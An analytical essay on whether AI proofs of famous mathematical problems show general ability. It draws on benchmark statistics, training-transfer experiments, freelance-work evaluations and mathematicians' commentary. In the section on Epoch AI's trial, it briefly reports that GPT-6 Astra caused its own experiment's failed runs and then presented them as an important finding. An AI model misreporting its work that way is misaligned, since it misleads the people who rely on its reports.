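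Benson-Tilsen adds that an impressive result should change people's view of both the system and the task. People usually conclude, rightly, that the system is more general than they had thought, but not that the task needs less general ability than they had thought.

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.20 that a system is general and 0.10 that a theorem has a shortcut a narrow system could find. A general system proves the theorem one time in ten. A narrow system also proves it one time in ten if the shortcut exists, and never otherwise. After a proof, the probability that the system is general rises to 0.71, and the probability of a shortcut rises to 0.36. Someone who never considered a shortcut would be certain that the system was general.

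Benson-Tilsen also thought that language models had fixed, partial concepts and would stop picking up new analogies well before people would. That view looks weaker in mathematics now that AI systems have settled famous open problems. But we can't infer ability at other work from success in mathematics, partly because developers now train their models very heavily on tasks whose answers can be checked.

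In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) makes a similar complaint about benchmarks in general, comparing them to IQ tests. People who practise parts of an IQ test get better at those parts, but their scores then predict less about their performance on anything else. Developers can fit a model to a test much more thoroughly than any tutor can coach a pupil. In one case he cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of a published set of physics questions, but only 26% of questions drawn from newly generated data.

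Fodor also points out that few benchmark designers have checked whether models with high scores also do well at useful work. In one set of interviews, 19 people who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models were mostly sceptical that they could learn much from the scores about performance on real tasks.

His evidence comes from older models, and some of his doubts are out of date. For example, he suspected that models might do well on FrontierMath by guessing the numerical answers with complicated tricks. Guessing can't explain a proof that software has checked line by line. But his demand for evidence that the scores predict useful work applies to proofs too.

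Gary Marcus (2026) asked the question most directly in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October. He wrote that the new system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". (Synthetic data is training material that computers generate.) He complained that OpenAI had not described the system's design or training, or given a failure rate. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported how many problems OpenAI had posed, which gives a rough failure rate, but they noted that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. Answering Marcus would require knowing how OpenAI trained the system, or how well it does other kinds of work, rather than seeing more proofs from it.

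### What a common factor is

The sceptics have to explain why models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists noticed long ago that pupils who are good at one school subject tend to be good at the rest, and they developed factor analysis to find how few underlying quantities could explain this.

Suppose we have scores in mathematics, programming and writing for a large number of models. The correlation between mathematics and programming is 0.72, between mathematics and writing 0.63, and between programming and writing 0.56. An analyst asks whether a single hidden quantity, the common factor, could produce all three figures. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

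- mathematics and programming: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- mathematics and writing: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- programming and writing: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

So loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit exactly. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 81% of the variation in mathematics and 49% in writing. One factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so a serious analysis needs many more tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

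The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 160 and the steepness 0.2 (both invented), a model at 170 should score 88% and a model at 150 should score 12%. Epoch AI finds the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. This is useful when old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them.

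The method produces a single number for each model whether or not a single ability exists. Scores for separate fields show some of the variation that this number leaves out. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. These differences are real but modest. The best overall score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.

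### Why a common factor need not mean transfer

Schools with good laboratories often also have good football pitches, because rich schools can afford both. A statistician who compared enough schools would find a common factor, but laying a new pitch doesn't improve a school's chemistry teaching.

AI companies may be in the same position. Suppose a model's skill in each field is the sum of its developer's budget and some luck that is independent from field to field. If the budget has a variance of 4 and the luck a variance of 1, the correlation between any two fields is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, which is a strong common factor. But a company that doubled its mathematics training and changed nothing else would get no improvement in writing. Time has the same effect as budget. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a collection that covers several years will show high correlations for that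 reason alone.

The same dispute arose over human intelligence. Charles Spearman thought the common factor in people's test scores reflected a real general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations between tests would also appear if the mind had many small, separate abilities and each test drew on a large random sample of them. Any two tests would then share some of these abilities, so their scores would correlate even without a general ability.

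Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think AI researchers can do without the idea of intelligence as a hidden trait. They separate the claim that a system succeeds across many tasks (generality) from the claim that an inner property called intelligence explains that success (realism). An engineer can build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, and score it on all three, without believing in "athletic intelligence". They also found that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predicted which models people preferred to use.

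Someone who only wants to choose a model may not care where the common factor comes from. A high score in mathematics will predict good writing as long as companies train for both. The prediction fails when a company puts most of its effort into mathematics, the possibility that worries Marcus. To rule it out, researchers have to change only the mathematics training and see what else changes.

### Training on mathematics alone

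Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 existing models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems by two methods.

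In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem itself, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
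| Fine-tuning on solutions with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions without it | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The other reasoning tests covered science, programming, planning and medicine. The non-reasoning tests included answering questions in a conversation and following instructions. Two of the averages that Huan and colleagues print for other reasoning don't match their test scores, so the table uses averages of those scores.

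Two models can have similar scores in mathematics and very different abilities elsewhere. The model that copied long solutions came within four points of the reinforcement-learning model in mathematics, but it lost more than half of its starting score on non-reasoning tasks.

Huan and colleagues traced the damage to how much each method had changed the model. They checked how highly the original model would have ranked each word that a trained model wrote. When they asked for a resignation email, the rankings had shifted for 14 words or parts of words in the reinforcement-learning model's reply and 158 in a fine-tuned model's reply. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful for solving equations but not for writing this kind of email.

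Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from transfer of reasoning. The starting model had learned to continue text but had not yet had the usual training as an assistant, and it scored just 10% on the conversation test. On the planning test, all three kinds of training raised its score from about 11% to between 65% and 69%. Such different methods produced almost the same gain, so the model probably had much of the ability already and mainly learned to give answers in the form the test required.

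*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an experiment that partly separates these effects, though only within mathematics. Researchers trained models to find counterexamples to false statements, then tested them on the school word problems of GSM8K, where the starting model already formatted its answers correctly. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone resulted in 82%. The five-point gain is much smaller than the jumps above.

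### Which way the transfer runs

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared training on mathematics with training on conversation. They gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter model the same amount of reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For conversation, where there is no single correct answer, a second model trained on people's preferences scored each reply. Another copy trained on an equal mix of the two, and the second model scored all of its answers.

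| Reinforcement learning on | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the percentage of replies that a judging model preferred to a rival model's replies, after a correction for length.

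Training on mathematics raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9 even though it contains no conversation, and a defender of formal tasks can cite this as evidence that success carries over. A sceptic can reply that training directly on conversation produced more than twice the gain. Using more checkable questions did not close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts, from many fields, scored 30.3. The pattern also held for a model twice the size and with a different model as the judge.

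More surprisingly, training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where mathematics training was slightly better. At this scale, much of the gain seems to come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from anything special about proofs and calculations.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Training a model of the same size on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its mathematics score by roughly 20 percentage points in every case. But its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the researchers trained it on those tasks. If almost any training improves mathematics, and mathematics training doesn't reliably improve even other formal tasks, a higher mathematics score is weak evidence that a model has improved at anything else.

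Training on puzzles can make a model much better at mathematics, however. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone, and what they call its "hard-math capability ceiling" rose from 16% to 36%. The full gain required rewarding the model for unusual correct solutions. This is transfer from one formal task to another, so it doesn't show that training on either would help with an email or a floor plan.

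*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) finds that the amount of transfer varies sharply with the field a model trains on. In some fields, a model can learn a lot that is of little use elsewhere. The paper proposes estimating, during training, how much training in each field will help with the others, and choosing the next field partly on that basis. Developers who used such a method would be deliberately training for breadth, so their models' success in mathematics would be better evidence of other abilities than the same success by a model trained for mathematics alone.

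These experiments show that training a model on mathematics can improve its performance on other work, but the transfer is incomplete and depends on the training method. All the models were small compared with the leading systems of late 2026, and most of the tests consisted of single questions or requests. Yin and colleagues did not test long tasks in which a model has to plan, use software and correct its own mistakes.

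### Paid work as a yardstick

Some people would avoid the question of transfer by testing AI systems on work that people pay for. A client who needs an animated advertisement doesn't care whether the animator's skill came from mathematics. Paid work includes things that formal tasks leave out, such as vague instructions, files that may or may not matter, and deciding when the work is good enough to send. Tasks can also be weighted roughly by what clients are willing to pay, so test designers don't have to choose the weights.

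Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An AI agent receives the freelancer's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with the freelancer's, and the score is the percentage of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7%, although it had full marks for mathematics on the ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where full marks represent the level of a well-educated adult. In 45.6% of failures, the work fell below a professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed.

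Thirteen months later, the results were very different. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It is hard to describe a model as a specialist in checkable tasks when it can match a professional on about two in five projects across such varied work.

These scores fit the capabilities index fairly well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index, and the two also scored about the same on freelance work. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 an index score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. (Astra's score is higher here than in Lee's comparison because the index changes as new results arrive.) Three models are too few to establish a correlation, but we would expect this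 order if there were a common factor.

The five-point gap on the index equals about four months of progress at the recent rate, yet it came with nearly twice as many successful projects. The way the projects are scored may explain much of this difference. Suppose each project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and a model gets each part right independently with probability 0.85. It will complete 20% of the projects. If the probability rises to 0.915, it will complete 41%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore double the amount of usable work while barely changing the score on a test that gives credit for each part.

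OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) samples work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. The first results came out within weeks of the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so two tests of paid work gave almost opposite impressions of what AI could do. GDPval's tasks are mostly self-contained office work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, whereas many freelance projects involve design, video or three-dimensional models.

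Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI affects some kinds of work much more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks are in areas where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and law. This selection makes sense for tracking the value of the leading models, but it is less suitable for measuring general ability because it excludes work for which AI is less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering.

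### Clear instructions and open-ended work

Averages over many jobs don't show whether models do better on the parts of a job that most resemble formal tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) looked more closely at a few jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results against the standards they use for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That was not enough for Epoch AI to hand over any of the tasks, because a person would still have had to find and fix the faults.

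The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart with far too much information in it. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The calculations in such a report could all be correct, so a checker that looked only at them could pass it.

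Benson-Tilsen's argument predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from a handful of tasks at one research organisation. The 65% also excludes a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard, even though they led the capabilities index.

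Users can reasonably reach a more favourable view of the same models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. In Mollick's experience, the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, in which computer work is only one part.

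Tests of paid work share some of the weaknesses of mathematical tests. Developers can train models for freelance projects as they did for competition problems, which would make the scores a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar jobs. Judging the work is slow and depends on opinion. When a project comes with a complete brief, the test also leaves out the conversations in which a freelancer finds out what the client wants. Even a perfect score would not answer Marcus's question about mathematics, because the companies that sell these models also train them for office work.

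### An experiment that would answer the question

A company with a large model could test whether success on formal tasks carries over by training one copy on formal tasks alone and then testing it on informal work. The model would first need its usual early training on text to be able to read the instructions. After that, the copy would practise only proofs, calculations and similar tasks, with a program checking every answer.

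A second copy would get a little training in responding to requests, without any difficult reasoning. This control would show how much of any improvement came from learning the expected form of an answer, which is the main doubt about Huan and colleagues' results. A third copy could get the same amount of practice at conversation, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment, to show whether formal tasks were a better source of general ability than the alternatives.

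Researchers would choose the informal work before the training began and keep it away from the developers. It should include long jobs with unclear instructions, and the people judging the results should not know which copy produced them. Suppose the control completes 22% of the jobs and the copy that practised formal tasks completes 35%. The 13-point difference would measure transfer, and a new proof from a system trained in the same way would be some evidence about its other work. If both completed 22%, Marcus's less flattering explanation would be right for that system.

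The answer might differ for another model or training method, as it did for the two methods that Huan and colleagues compared. The experiment would also be expensive at the scale of the leading models, and the companies able to run it have little commercial reason to train a copy they don't intend to sell.

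## What makes a machine's mathematical result impressive

A formal task can have an answer that nobody foresaw, so judging AI by its surprises need not conflict with judging it by its proofs. In March 2016 AlphaGo played the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move looked so odd that commentators suspected a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, estimated the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000, a surprisal of about 13 bits. It won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so this was a surprise on a formal task. It was also a success at the one task DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to do, and the program could do nothing else.

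AI systems produced many more surprises in mathematics in 2026. Three of the best known are the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. All three are correct, so the argument has been about how much credit they deserve.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface, and how fast that maximum grows as n increases. Nine points spaced one unit apart along a line give eight such pairs, and nine in a three-by-three square grid with the same spacing give twelve.

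Shrinking the grid can produce more pairs of points exactly one unit apart. With a spacing of one-fifth of a unit, each point away from the edges has twelve others one unit away, compared with four in a grid with unit spacing. Four of the twelve are five steps along the same row or column. The other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that nobody could do much better, so that the number would always grow more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero, however small.

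Most experts seem to have believed him. Noga Alon of Princeton thinks every mathematician in the field had considered the problem. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems at the time.

We can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and made the grid larger. The model kept the size limit fixed and used increasingly complicated number systems, in which many more differences have length exactly 1. Number theorists had known for decades that suitable systems exist, but hardly anyone had connected them with this problem.

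In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and comment on it separately. Will Sawin explains why specialists might have missed the idea. If they choose one number system and enlarge the grid, they get the same growth as Erdős did, whichever system they choose, so they see no sign that changing the system will help. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a check of the argument in 14,831 lines of Lean. The check assumes two older theorems without proving them.

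The nine mathematicians' version gives an explicit exponent of 1 plus about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Sawin has since raised to about 1.014. Even with Sawin's exponent, a trillion times as many points would guarantee each point only about one and a half times as many partners. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3), as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Senger had been stuck on the upper bound since 2021 and published the unfinished work because the disproof had revived interest.

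The Fields medallist Tim Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and felt relieved the next morning when he learned the model had disproved it. Without knowing the details, he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea. He stressed that he wasn't saying the model had found its result this way.

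Thomas Bloom was also a little less surprised once he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction. But Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample and failed. He called the construction intimidating even for someone who knows the plan, and warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

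### A formula that fits in one post

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn some numbers into others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. We can picture a rule that takes three numbers and returns three as moving every point of space to a new position. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squashes space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never crushes or folds space, and we can reverse it near any point. The conjecture was that another rule of the same kind then reverses it everywhere.

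A spiral ramp in a car park shows how the two could differ. Seen from above, each small patch of ramp covers its own patch of ground, but a car on the second floor can be directly above one on the first, so we can't tell which floor a car is on from its position on the ground alone.

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional question to 1884 and the general one to 1939. Several people claimed proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and each time others found an error. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample in three dimensions on X. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to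 the formula. The rule turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the rule has no inverse. A longer calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Checks in the proof assistant Lean appeared on the same day, and Ramos and colleagues wrote an independent one for a second proof assistant, Isabelle.

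The formula is easy to check but would have been hard to find by chance. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that a constant determinant would ordinarily require 1,299 separate coefficients to cancel, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The three polynomials together have only 360. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such an example.

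Tao also explains why the formula works, building on a geometric account that others found after the announcement. We can split the product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a single factor and a pair in three ways, depending on which factor we leave by itself. Multiplying the single factor by the pair therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. But if the single factor shares no root with the pair, a slight change to the inputs can't turn one split into another, so the multiplication is reversible nearby. The remaining step is to cut the space of inputs down to a slice equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify by calculation that a suitable slice exists, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

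The two-dimensional conjecture is still open, and computer searches have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the answer has n² entries. The school method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. Researchers have since looked for the smallest possible exponent, which can't be below 2 because just writing down the answer takes n² steps.

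Over the decades, researchers lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October. In November it released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Outside researchers have independently re-proved the faster method.

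If we double n, the school method takes 8 times as many steps. An exponent of 2.37 would make that about 5.2 times, and 2.25 makes it about 4.8. People who expected an exponent of 2 were hoping for 4. (These figures are for very large tables, and a method with a better exponent can be slower on tables of practical size.)

The October result was a large improvement, but it fitted the usual expectation because it looked like another step towards 2. Only the November result contradicted that expectation. It is also hard to dismiss in the way Gowers could imagine dismissing a counterexample, because a proof that no faster method exists has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. A machine can't find such a proof by trying methods until one works.

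### Standards that disagree

A problem's age is the easiest standard to apply, but it is a poor guide to how hard people looked in the right direction. The general Jacobian conjecture had been open for 87 years and the unit distance problem for 80. Bloom thinks most of the human effort on unit distances went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős believed it so firmly. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as the experts spent studying the AI's proof. Nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. The problem's age therefore partly reflects a lack of attention, which makes the machine's solution less impressive than the age alone suggests.

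A result can also impress by contradicting what experts believed, as the unit distance and matrix results did. It is harder to tell what experts believed about the Jacobian conjecture. The failed proofs suggest that many people thought it was true, but in 2017 someone remarked on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample.

Judging by novelty of method produces yet another ranking. The unit distance proof combined old ingredients in a new way. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, took it as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less enthusiastic, noting that the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Outsiders could not at first judge the method behind the Jacobian counterexample, because Anthropic had not published the prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens reported the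 news.

One of OpenAI's October results, on the Riemann zeta function, shows most clearly the difference between a novel result and an unexpected one. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The ones that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. The new proof excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. (Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis came a month later.) Yet OpenAI's paper presents its contribution, which includes a new counting technique, as making two existing methods work together.

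How impressive a result is also depends on how much search it took. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars of computing power. By contrast, OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from one prompt. The less searching a system needs, the better the evidence that it can tell promising ideas from poor ones. But a problem that needs more searching may also be harder, so we can't rank results by the amount of search alone.

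Gowers and his research group at Cambridge have been trying to define difficulty in a way that takes search into account. Imagine giving experts a series of hints, written in as few bits as possible, until they can finish the proof themselves. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because experts without hints could try all 2^k possible strings of hints. Ten bits contribute about a thousand to the total and twenty bits about a million.

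For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That hint takes one bit if both answers seem equally likely. But an expert who gives the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false would be surprised by 4.3 bits, and Gowers thinks the measure should reflect that surprise. Further hints would suggest generalising Erdős's grid and using increasingly complicated number systems. Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints is fairly short, and probably much shorter than the series for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related distance problem.

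On this measure, a firm belief in the wrong answer makes a problem harder for the people who hold it, but not necessarily for a machine. Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample, so it hardly needed the hint that the experts lacked. Part of what surprised people about the result may have made little difference to how hard the problem was for the model.

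The last standard is how much people learn from the result. Bloom asks whether we now understand discrete geometry better and answers with "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to matter much more to such questions than anyone had suspected. The Jacobian counterexample came with no explanation, but mathematicians had a fairly good one within days. The ranking of the results depends on the standard, and someone who calls one of them the most impressive has usually picked a standard without saying so.

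### Does an explained trick impress less?

In December 2025 Tao doubted that current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence. He suggested that they were developing "artificial general cleverness" instead, the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat improvised means. A system might rely on chance, brute computation or tricks from its training data, and people could use strict checks to discard its many bad ideas. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in humans, but Tao thought they were much less connected in AI. The technology could therefore be useful and impressive but also disappointing, much as a magic trick loses some of its wonder once we know how it is done.

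Learning the method should sometimes lower our estimate of ability. Suppose a magician names the card you are holding. Before you know how, you might think the magician is very good at reading faces, which would also be useful at poker. If the deck turns out to be marked, you have no reason to expect the same success with an unmarked one. Learning how Deep Blue played chess similarly gave people somewhat less reason to expect it to do well at other tasks.

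Bloom attributes the unit distance result to patience with unpromising approaches and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The same combination should help with any problem whose solution draws on neglected ideas from another field, so it isn't narrow even if we call it a trick. This explanation makes the result less mysterious, but we can also use it to predict where similar results are likely.

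Another problem with counting explanation against the solver is that human mathematicians would lose credit too. They break every good proof into steps that a reader can follow, and a reader who has followed them all may wonder what was so hard. Bringsjord refused to credit the theorem prover OTTER because its designer could explain how it worked, and his reasoning has the same weakness.

It also matters which question an explanation answers. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample explains why the formula works, but not how Fable found it, which corresponds to the magician's method. Someone could understand every line of it and still not know whether the model had reasoned towards the formula or tried a huge number of candidates in some well-chosen family.

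In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Terence Tao*), Tao focuses less on whether AI deserves to be called intelligent. He compares the present to the Copernican revolution, which moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. In his view, people used to put human intelligence at the centre and now have to reconsider which tasks require intelligence. He also says that AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, so the hard part is now to check them and work out which ones matter.

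In a talk at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao asked mathematicians to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and to ask what they want from mathematics. He described finding and checking a proof as early stages, and thought AI was already pretty good at them. After that, somebody has to explain the result, other mathematicians have to find it worth using, and eventually it should reach the textbooks, where engineers and physicists will look for it. In the past, he said, mathematicians could rely on their results alone, but this stopped working once machines could produce outcomes without showing the process.

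### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Two months later, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark, when mathematicians treat solving problems only as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding.

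A proxy is something we measure because it usually goes with what we really want. Solving a famous problem was a very good proxy when people did it, because they could hardly succeed without some new insight. The medallists say that, at least in the past, a solution to a famous problem was a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about the proof, simplifying it and connecting it to earlier work, until a student could learn it from a textbook.

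The connection depended on how people work, so it may not hold for machines. For one thing, a company can release hundreds of proofs in a day, but it can't make mathematicians study them, and the medallists fear that ideas nobody takes up will never become part of mathematics. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on its October release similarly called it the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

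The other weak point is which problems get solved. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, observes that few well-known problems have had short, clever solutions, but suspects that we are about to discover quite a few more. People may have missed these solutions because they settled early on a wrong belief or because the answer needed ideas from a field they didn't know. AI systems have an advantage on exactly these problems. As with chess, the first famous problems they solve may therefore be an unusual sample, whose solutions contain less new theory than earlier ones did.

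TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich on OpenAI's progress towards the Riemann hypothesis: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The condition matters because a committee that gives a young mathematician a medal for one proof can reasonably expect that person to have deep knowledge, good judgement about problems and a promising future. Benson-Tilsen's "broken inference" suggests that we can't expect the same of a machine just because it produced the proof.

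The declaration is mostly about the health of mathematics, though, and is not a verdict on what AI can do. A proof that teaches mathematicians nothing may still have required a great deal of ability to find. The three results also don't suggest that the proxy has failed completely, since people learned something about geometry from the first and about polynomials from the second.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

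Whatever standard we use, we can judge a success better if we know how many failures came with it. Wood warns that the unit distance proof doesn't show how often AI claimed a proof and was wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them (Willison (2026)). theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%.

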